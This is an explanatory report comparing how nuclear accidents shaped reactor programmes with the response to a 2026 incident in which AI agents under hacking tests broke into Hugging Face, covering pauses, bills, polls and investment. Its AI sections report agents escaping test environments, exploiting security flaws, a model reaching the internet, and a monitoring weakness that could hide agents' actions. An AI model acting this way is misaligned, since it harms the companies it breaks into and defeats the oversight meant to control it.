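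Slower building also left countries with older plants. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to those elsewhere. Makarin and colleagues used records of past incidents to predict risk from a reactor's age and design, and found that predicted risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of the average. Slower building should have these effects whatever its cause.

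The record of actual incidents is more reassuring than that prediction. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents and incidents between 1946 and 2014 and estimated the cost of each in dollars, counting every death as $6 million. For events costing at least $20 million, the yearly number per working reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped clearly around the time of Chernobyl, and has since stayed roughly level, even though the fleet has aged considerably after 1990. That level is 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor a year, or about one a year worldwide.

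Wheatley and colleagues also found that the size of events changed soon after Three Mile Island. The median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, which they think may reflect both better safety and fuller reporting of small events. But the largest events became much larger compared with the rest, and Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the total cost of all 174 events in their list. They suggest that tighter control of a complicated system may suppress small failures but leave rare extreme ones, or even make them worse. Chernobyl did not noticeably change the size of events. The same researchers enlarged their list to 216 events in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016).

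Accidents therefore seem to have made the surviving reactors better at avoiding ordinary problems, a benefit to weigh against the lost reactors. It is much less clear whether the accidents made another Fukushima less likely, because a few very large events dominate the total and nobody can estimate their frequency well.

### Why some accidents change policy

Statistics on reactor numbers can't explain why the same accident ended one country's nuclear programme and barely affected another's. Three theories from political science and psychology each help explain a different part of this.

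The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) to explain how focusing events work. He stressed that the public and policymakers learn of such an event at the same time. Officials who control an issue usually prefer to keep it quiet, and a focusing event makes that harder, but this matters only if organised critics exist. The theory fits Italy, where campaigners had wanted a referendum since the 1970s and got one only after Chernobyl. The theory predicts little about which side wins afterwards.

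Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used American nuclear power as a leading example in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In the 1950s a small group of officials, companies and members of Congress controlled nuclear policy, and most people associated reactors with progress and cheap electricity. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, which depends on a favourable public image and on keeping decisions among supporters. From the late 1960s press coverage turned critical, and opponents took their case to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Bad publicity attracted more critics, who generated more of it. In their account the industry had lost control well before Three Mile Island, which matches the dates of the collapse in orders. The accident made it very hard for the industry to regain its old position.

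The psychologist Paul Slovic explained why an accident that killed nobody could matter so much. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he found that ordinary people judge hazards largely by how much they dread them and how unfamiliar they seem, while experts look mainly at expected deaths. Nuclear power scored very high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic argued that a train crash may kill dozens and change little because people think they understand trains, while a small reactor failure looks like a warning that something much worse could happen, and the consequences spread to the company, the industry and other technologies. After Chernobyl, for example, positive opinions of nuclear power in Finland fell from 35% to 22%, according to survey data that Makarin and colleagues cite.

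Slovic's theory explains public alarm better than it explains policy. The French public was also alarmed, but the government finished its reactors. Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei describes, studied Sweden's 1980 referendum. He concluded that it would not have happened without Three Mile Island, but that party leaders acted mainly from short-term interests. In his view, an accident changes policy when people in power see a threat to their votes or their unity, or a chance to improve them. That seems right for Sweden, the Italian Socialists, and Angela Merkel in March 2011.

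### Conditions that recur where programmes stopped

The six main national cases differed in three ways that seem to matter.

| Country and accident | Building had already stalled | A large party could gain by opposing reactors | Regions, towns or voters could block reactors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly any new orders; most working reactors kept running |
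| Italy, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All closed by 1990 |
| Germany, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All closed by 2023 |
| Sweden, 1979 | No | Yes | Only by a nonbinding vote | Six more finished; six of twelve closed later |
| France, 1986 | Almost | No | No | About 20 more finished |
| Japan, 2011 | No | Briefly | Yes | All stopped; 15 have restarted |

Stalled reactor construction is associated with an absence of new orders afterwards, as in the United States, but it doesn't by itself lead a government to close working reactors. Italy and Germany did close theirs, and in both countries a large party expected to gain votes over the decision or feared losing them. Six countries are too few to prove such a rule, and some entries in the table depend on judgement. Italy's Socialists, for instance, changed sides only after the accident.

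Local power to block reactors matters most for plants that haven't been built yet. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, unlike coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, which suggests that opponents can raise costs even where they fail to stop a project. Japan is the main case in which local power kept operable reactors shut, though a new regulator and stricter rules also contributed.

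A government can give up reactors more easily when it can replace their electricity. Germany had coal and growing renewables, and Italy could import electricity from its neighbours, but Sweden, which got about half its electricity from reactors, kept missing its own phase-out deadlines. Rapid growth in demand also protects a programme. Csereklyei found that the effect of Chernobyl wore off in China, India and South Korea, which all needed much more electricity.

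An accident's severity and distance are poor guides to how much it affects a country's nuclear programme. Three Mile Island released almost no radiation, but it harmed American nuclear power more than Chernobyl harmed French nuclear power. Csereklyei compared each capital's distance from Chernobyl with how long the accident held back construction, and found no pattern. The Kennan Institute suggests that countries nearer the plant seem less affected by the memory of the accident. Ukraine, where it happened, gets more than half of its electricity from nuclear power.

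## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and its aftermath

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, later analysed the agents' behaviour. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents involving their own systems.

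The breach is the nearest thing AI has had to a reactor accident. As at Three Mile Island, nobody seems to have been physically hurt, and most of the alarm was about what might happen next time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Babcock and Wilcox and the NRC made much the same mistake after the 1977 failure at Davis-Besse.

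The investigation was less independent than the one that President Carter ordered in 1979. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's request and examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for information about the earlier warnings.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The industry can therefore argue that the products people use are different, much as American utilities could argue that their reactors were a different type from Chernobyl's. The disclosures from three other developers weaken that argument, at least as a defence of how companies test their models.

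### Pauses, a shelved model and calls to slow down

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. The pause covered the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, and OpenAI said it lasted two weeks. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

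The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restarted on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to the company, as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

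It is unclear how complete the repairs were. On 22 October METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

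These pauses were much shorter than the nuclear ones, and OpenAI decided when to stop and when its repairs were good enough to start again. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made that decision. Eleven days may have been long enough to fix the particular faults, but no outside body had the power to overrule OpenAI.

Withholding a product probably cost more. OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and postponed its plan to sell shares to the public this year, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had described the release as shelved, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its limits. That wording leaves open a later release, so the cancellation may turn out to be a delay. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which it had begun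 releasing on 3 September, whereas a utility that abandoned a half-built reactor in the early 1980s had nothing to sell from it.

Employees of AI developers called for an industry-wide slowdown in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in an essay on 12 September. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), company leaders want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Reactor manufacturers never asked for a slowdown in 1979, when the industry mostly wanted its licences back. But a call for a joint slowdown commits no company until the others agree. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies as a first step, and several large developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal and external reviews.

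### Congress, the regulators and the election

For a few days in September a federal law looked possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, which may partly explain why agreement was difficult. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

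By 16 September the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Less than two weeks later the talks had stalled, and the same reporters doubted that the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

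Several of the bills now before Congress were introduced before the breach. Most of the table's details come from a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The information on the data-centre moratorium comes from NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026).

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
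|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026 | Require incident reports and independent audits; let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | June 2026 | Pause construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Bar the release of superintelligent AI, and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public |
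| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | September 2026 | Speed up permits for large projects; make data centres pay for their own grid upgrades |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and 11 members from both parties have joined him. The bill's emergency power is the closest in the table to the NRC's authority to shut down a reactor. Of the other proposals, a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy responds most directly to events like the breach, because it would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

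Only the last bill in the table has passed either chamber. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and it still needs a vote in the House of Representatives, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects* (2026). It would charge data centres for their grid connections but also limit legal challenges under environmental laws, so it might well make data centres easier to build. By contrast, the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 made reactors harder to build.

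Inquiries began sooner than legislation, though the breach did not prompt all of them. Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, told Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the whole industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That investigation had reportedly started before OpenAI disclosed the breach. A hearing in Australia dealt with a separate breach. As far as the published record shows, none of these has yet led to a penalty or an order to change anything.

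New York finalised the main new state law, the RAISE Act, in the spring, also before the breach. The act regulates developers of frontier models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of California's AI legislation came from Scott Wiener, a state legislator who won a seat in Congress in November.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he has said repeatedly, according to NDTV. Jimmy Carter also wanted the US reactor programme to continue, but the NRC could stop licensing without his approval. No American agency has comparable power over AI training, so Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle to a slowdown.

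The Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, which may weaken his position from January. *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the victory mainly to dissatisfaction with Trump, his war in Iran and the cost of fuel. AI also mattered to many voters. Crowell & Moring report that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, and that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

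The exit poll also combined two issues that may be largely unrelated. People who live near data centres were already objecting to noise and rising electricity bills before any agent broke into Hugging Face. In a poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern and 21% named job losses. The ballot measures are the most binding restrictions on AI of the past five months, but voters would probably have passed most of them without the breach. Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, has promised to halt new data centres in one of the country's fastest-growing markets, which also looks mostly like a local dispute over land, water and power. Still, a local veto can stop a national programme whatever its motive, as Italian planners discovered.

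### Spending, revenue and new models

Investment in data centres has continued. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In late July, Amazon raised its figure to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Those increases came days after OpenAI's disclosure, too soon to show whether the breach had affected investment plans. The chip maker Nvidia's forecast on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure, is slightly better evidence. Nvidia expected sales of $108 billion in its next quarter, up from $96 billion in the quarter just ended.

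Reported revenue also shows no sign that customers left, although these figures are less reliable. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Reported figures for OpenAI rose from over $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $70 billion at the end of September, but the second figure comes from unnamed sources and the jump is suspiciously large.

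Companies also kept releasing new models. After GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Releases are a poor measure of the breach's effect because developers had presumably done much of the work on these models before July. Grid connections were a poor measure of Chernobyl's effect for the same reason. Orders for chips and buildings are a better guide to what companies intend to do next, and so far those have grown.

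Investors were alarmed by the election rather than the breach. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell by 5.56%, its largest drop in 19 months. Nvidia lost 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%. But few analysts expected a halt in construction. Reuters' *AI data center stocks dip, renewables surge after Democrat sweep* (2026) reports doubts that any law could meaningfully stall it. Praveen Agrawal, the head of the bank OakNorth's Indian business, told NDTV that capacity already being built should keep new models coming through 2028, and that projects planned for later were at risk. His bank depends on AI, so he isn't neutral, but the number of American reactors also kept rising for more than a decade after orders stopped. If data-centre orders collapsed next year, the effect on models might not be visible until 2029.

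### Opinion before and after July

Polls taken since July show widespread worry about AI, but most of it existed before then. Three polls this year have asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast. Fox News asked in January (RealClearPolling), The Economist and YouGov in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in late September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

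| Poll | Date | AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 2026 | 59% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 64% |

The wording and samples differ, so the fall from 71% to 64% doesn't mean that people relaxed over the summer. But a large shift caused by the breach should be visible even in data this rough, and none is.

Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of a change in opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and describes this as "little changed" from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September, 39% thought that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March, according to The Straits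 Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents, a change of three points could easily be due to chance. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is more emphatic, and YouGov's September poll found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

Even a real increase in September would be hard to attribute to the breach. That month an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. Concern had also grown before the breach. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in late June, two weeks before the breach,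 compared with 37% in 2021. Among people over 30, most of that rise had happened by 2023.

Support for new reactors fell much more clearly after Three Mile Island. One possible reason is that the breach frightened people less than the possibility of deliberate misuse did. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The breach also involved computer systems that few people outside the industry use, whereas people in central Pennsylvania had to decide whether to leave home.

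Americans seem to want AI development to slow down. Quinnipiac found that 30% would stop the development of powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% would slow it down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Trump can therefore claim public support for his main argument, although 67% disapprove of how he has handled AI.

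Neither American party has a clear advantage on AI yet. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on the issue, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. In Germany and Italy, a large party gained or expected to gain from opposing reactors. Neither American party has yet taken the equivalent role in AI politics, though Sanders and some newly elected Democrats are trying to fill it, as are Republicans such as Hawley.

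### Five months on

So far the response has been mostly voluntary. OpenAI paused twice and withheld a model, and the large developers made promises that no court can enforce. No government has halted frontier training, and Congress has passed no new safety rules for it. The election has made tighter rules more likely, but a president who opposes them can veto a bill. The investor Ritesh Malik, also quoted by NDTV, expects no sweeping federal law before 2029. A halt before then is more likely to result from another incident or from local opposition to data centres than from anything now before Congress.

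Five months is a short time compared with how long nuclear programmes took to change after accidents. A similar judgement of Three Mile Island in the autumn of 1979 would have come before Carter's commission reported and before INPO formally existed. Five months after Chernobyl, Italy was still building the nuclear plant at Montalto di Castro. Germany did pass its phase-out law within five months of Fukushima, but that law largely restored the phase-out of 2002.

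The next few months should give better evidence on both sides. The new Congress meets in early January, just after New York's law takes effect, and the largest technology companies usually announce their spending plans for the year a few weeks later. Those will be the first annual plans they have made entirely since the breach.

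## Whether one AI incident could redirect the technology

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks AI has already had its Three Mile Island and will soon have its Chernobyl. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he compared this summer's break-ins by AI agents to the 1979 accident in an interview with the Guardian in early November. Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026) reports that he expected something far worse by the end of 2027, which "may be enough to make people really pay attention". He meant a cyberattack that blacks out power grids or stops the global payment system for a week.

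Hinton hopes such an event would push "world leaders other than Trump" to act, according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea provoca un „Cernobîl”* reports that he wants something like drug licensing, in which developers must show through independent tests that a model's benefits exceed its risks before releasing it. That is well short of a halt. In 2023 he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and argued that China wouldn't stop if the United States did, according to Fortune (2023).

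### The fear of an AI Chernobyl

Many people who compare AI with nuclear power fear the reaction to a disaster at least as much as the disaster itself. The fullest statement of this fear is *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS argued that a single disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology would turn an already worried public against AI. It expected voters to demand heavy regulation, which would delay new medicines and economic growth and let China overtake the United States. CNAS therefore wanted light oversight in advance, including a central system for reporting AI incidents, response plans agreed with companies, and enough government experts to test new models.

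CNAS relied on high estimates of how much accidents set back nuclear power. It cited a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide associated with Three Mile Island, and said countries were over 90% less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. Csereklyei found that Three Mile Island reduced construction starts only in the United States, and Brutschin and colleagues found that accidents played a minor role in when countries got their first reactor. CNAS also attributed the loss of all 17 German reactors to Fukushima without mentioning Germany's 2002 phase-out law. If the true effects were smaller, an AI disaster might cause an expensive delay rather than a generation of lost progress, though preparing for one would still be reasonable.

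Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told a conference in Beijing this year that almost everyone in the field could agree that AI does not need a Chernobyl moment. He didn't develop the analogy, according to Mediafax's *Cercetătorii se tem că ar putea urma o catastrofă globală*. People can agree with him because they fear the harm or because they fear the rules that would follow it.

In October, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing their response to a public and political revolt after a catastrophe (republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack on banks, the internet, power or water, and many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it ran such exercises but did not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

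Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, compares AI to airships rather than nuclear power. He told the Guardian in February that the Hindenburg disaster "destroyed global interest in airships" and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment, as Futurism reported. That month he also gave a public lecture on how far current AI falls short of earlier hopes, according to the Royal Society's *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026).

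The Hindenburg burned while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people, and passenger airships never recovered. But Britain had already given up airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, and the US Navy had lost its two largest in 1933 and 1935. By 1937 one German company ran the only passenger air service across the Atlantic, and aeroplanes were about to replace it, with regular transatlantic passenger flights starting in 1939. Like Three Mile Island, the Hindenburg is blamed for a decline that was already under way. AI, by contrast, has several leading companies and no rival technology that does the same job better.

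Trevor Klee made the boldest version of the argument in a 2022 essay competition on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The sponsor put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, and Klee said it should be 2%. He complained that forecasters considered only technical factors, such as faster chips and better algorithms, and said nuclear executives had once made the same mistake. He expected a less capable AI to cause a frightening, well-publicised accident first, and the response to delay AGI by decades.

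Klee imagined a school security system that will not unlock the doors during a shooting, and a drug cartel that uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine. He also thought a military accident was likely. He wrote that none of these would stop AI by itself, but each would bring new rules, and the rules would add up. He added that investors in the nuclear industry presumably stopped backing new reactor designs because they expected nobody would ever get permission to build one.

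To cut the probability from 20% to 2%, a backlash would have to prevent AGI in nine out of ten of the cases where engineers would otherwise have built it by 2043, and do so in every country able to build it. The events of this summer also count against Klee. Agents escaped and broke into another company, which is close to what he had in mind, but the "padlocks placed on server rooms" that he had predicted did not follow. His complaint about forecasts is much more persuasive, because a forecast that allows nothing for political delay is very probably too early, even if 18 percentage points is far too large a correction.

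### Three Mile Island as a model for a warning shot

In 2022 a fellow on a Stanford summer research programme studied Three Mile Island to predict how Americans would respond to an AI warning shot. The fellow gave a probability for each conclusion, which makes the work unusually easy to check. The table compares the five main claims with the nuclear record and with events since July.

| Claim | Probability | Evidence |
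|---|---|---|
| A warning shot can change public opinion quickly and strongly | 95% | Support for new reactors fell sharply in 1979. American opinion on AI hardly moved after the July breach. |
| Earlier debate, fiction, press coverage and distrust matter more than the size of the accident | 90% | Three Mile Island hurt American nuclear power more than Chernobyl hurt French nuclear power. But within Sweden, the Green vote rose most where the most fallout landed. |
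| Confusion about the technology may hide the danger beforehand and increase fear afterwards | 50% | In one 1979 poll, 36% thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud. |
| Campaigners do much better as part of a broad coalition | 85% | Germany fits well. Finland fits badly, because its parliament approved a fifth reactor in 2002. |
| The response from lawmakers will be ineffective by default | 80% | Congress has passed no safety rules for frontier AI since July. |

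The fellow acknowledged that the work took about 50 hours, covered one accident, and based its probabilities more on prior beliefs than on the evidence of 1979. The highest probability is also the least informative, because it is for the claim that the public is capable of a strong reaction, which one example is enough to prove. It doesn't measure how often accidents produce such a reaction, and the fellow noted that several earlier American reactor accidents, some fatal, had attracted little attention.

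Some of the conditions of 1979 will be hard to repeat. In the first week after Three Mile Island, the American networks gave the accident 40% of their evening news, partly because little else was happening. Stories about the July breach had to compete with a war in Iran and a congressional campaign. The share of Americans with no opinion on new reactors fell from over 20% to under 10% immediately after the accident, so many people formed their first opinion in response to it. By the summer of 2026, most Americans already had a view of AI, and it was mostly unfavourable.

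The fellow suggested that people who want AI regulated should use realistic fiction about AI to prepare the public before a warning shot, as *The China Syndrome* had done by accident, and should also make allies and have detailed policies ready. The advice about policies seems right, but fiction is a doubtful way to prepare people. Audiences have been watching machines turn on humanity for over forty years, and someone who expects *The Terminator* may well find a break-in at a software company reassuring by comparison.

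It is also harder to assign responsibility for an AI incident than for a reactor meltdown, which has a known place, date and owner. Axios described a recent theft of data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers as the work of a hacker from China who used AI tools, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, summarising the same Axios article, blamed "rogue AI agents". Readers of the first account might want stricter policing, while readers of the second might want to stop the AI companies. Sometimes the public may never learn whether AI was involved. For example, according to Futurism, the US military has refused to say whether it used AI to plan a strike that killed more than 160 people at an Iranian elementary school.

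### How AI differs from reactors

A reactor stays in one place, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it on other computers. Several developers publish open-weight models, which means anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model. No government could recall those copies after an accident. Axios reported that most cybersecurity professionals see no answer to the misuse of such models except more AI. Casper argues in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* that the two countries share an interest in overseeing the most capable open-weight models, and the time to do that is before publication.

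Copying protects only the models that already exist. Training a better one requires a huge data centre, which is as fixed as a power station and needs land and a grid connection. An incident could therefore stop the next generation of models while people went on using the current one. That would resemble the United States after 1979, where utilities stopped ordering reactors but ran their existing ones for decades.

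In 2025, Vice President JD Vance raised the usual objection to an American pause on AI: "If we take a pause, does [China] not take a pause?" (quoted in Axios, *What if they're right?*, 2025). He feared that Americans would end up under the power of Chinese AI. Nuclear power offers no real test of this argument, because Germany could close its reactors without worrying that French reactors would then threaten it.

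There are two replies. Klee thinks Chinese officials would clamp down too, because they react harshly to anything that might threaten their control. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the idea of a race assumes the winner gets something worth having. If the technology would be dangerous to whoever built it, each side has its own reason to slow down. Her argument would sway only governments that already believe in the danger, and a serious incident is one of the few things that might convince the others.

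Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and will spread gradually through many separate uses. If so, an accident in one use should mostly change the rules for that use. Electricity has killed many people, and lawmakers responded with wiring codes. Nuclear power had only one large civilian use, so an accident at one plant hurt the prospects of the whole technology.

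Investment in AI also gives people a financial reason to defend it. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, compares the spending on data centres and power supply to the nineteenth-century railway boom and warns that it has created strong vested interests against oversight. Digital Trends similarly argues that serious restrictions might now damage the wider economy. American utilities in 1979, by contrast, had more generating capacity than they could use and good reasons to cancel reactors.

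A boom that depends on confident investors can end without any new law. A September column in Jewish World Review warned that a sharp reversal in sentiment would devastate markets. Three Mile Island alarmed utilities partly because it nearly ruined the plant's owner. An AI company that faced lawsuits over a week-long blackout might frighten lenders in the same way, and its competitors would then pay more to borrow.

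The NRC could stop issuing permits in 1979 because nobody could legally build or run a reactor without one. American AI developers need no such permission. This spring, after Anthropic announced the powerful Claude Mythos, the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models before their release, according to Tech Policy Press. The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power to stop a developer, but Congress hasn't passed it, so after an incident officials would first have to create that power.

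Congress might act quickly after an AI incident. One Democratic aide pointed out to Axios that the parties had worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic. In 2008 Congress passed its bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. But it was spending money to save an industry, which is usually easier than closing one.

Reactor manufacturers told the public that a serious accident was close to impossible. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that AI executives instead publicise the chance that their products could wipe out civilisation. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), these warnings reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps with fundraising but frightens customers. The manufacturers' assurances made Three Mile Island more damaging.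 After an AI incident, a company could say that it had warned everybody, but voters might still blame it.

Together, these differences make a worldwide halt unlikely, but restraining a profitable technology may still be possible. Grace lists cases where people held a technology back, including genetically modified food, human cloning and the early genetic engineering experiments that biologists agreed to pause in the 1970s. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because technologies that nobody built leave little trace. Most of these examples were less profitable than AI when people restrained them. Genetically modified crops are perhaps the closest comparison, and Europe restricted them while farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planted them on a vast scale.

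### The nuclear conditions applied to AI

The countries that gave up most of their nuclear programmes shared several conditions before or soon after the accident. The table applies those conditions to AI and adds a further one, the legal power to order a stop.

| Condition | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth had already stalled | No | Few frontier developers to begin with | No |
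| A large party could gain by opposing the technology | Not yet | Not yet | No rival parties |
| Towns, regions or voters could block it | Data centres only | Data centres, in some countries | Rarely |
| Organised critics were ready | Yes, but divided | Yes, but divided | Few |
| The country could do without it | Newer models, probably | Newer models, probably | Newer models, at a political cost |
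| Officials could order a stop | Not without a new law | For models sold in the EU | Yes |

American companies are still increasing their spending on data centres, so an incident next year would hit an industry that is expanding. China's industry is growing too, under rules that were introduced early. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) summarised that Beijing regulated AI and Chinese companies then took off. Europe is different because few of its companies train frontier models. In Fuhrmann's study, reactor accidents deterred newcomers most, so by analogy an incident might discourage Europeans from building frontier models. They would probably keep using American or Chinese ones.

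This condition could change without any accident. If investors lose patience in 2027 because profits disappoint, and an incident follows a few months later, many people will blame the incident for the slump.

**Party competition.** An NBC News poll in March found that only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, making it less popular than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios they feared a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 presidential election. Neither party owns the issue yet, and AI companies expect Democrats to be divided over it, according to Axios. But Italy's Socialists supported nuclear power until Chernobyl and changed sides within months. A single American incident would be more likely to change party competition than any of the other conditions.

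European parties mostly argue about how strictly to regulate AI, and few politicians want to do without it. China has no opposition party that could benefit from an accident, but its leaders' fear of losing control might have a similar effect. Klee cites their crackdown on technology companies and their COVID lockdowns as proof that they will sacrifice growth to keep control.

**Local vetoes.** American voters approved more than 40 measures against data centres in November. In 2022 the Dutch government stopped issuing permits for the largest data centres for nine months because of the land and electricity they used. Protests occasionally succeed in China too. In 2013 the city of Jiangmen cancelled a uranium processing plant after residents marched against it.

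A veto on a data centre is weaker than a veto on a reactor, however. A power station has to connect to the grid it supplies, but a model works equally well whether its owner trains it in Texas, Norway or the Gulf. Local opposition would have to be very widespread to slow the whole industry, though it can raise costs.

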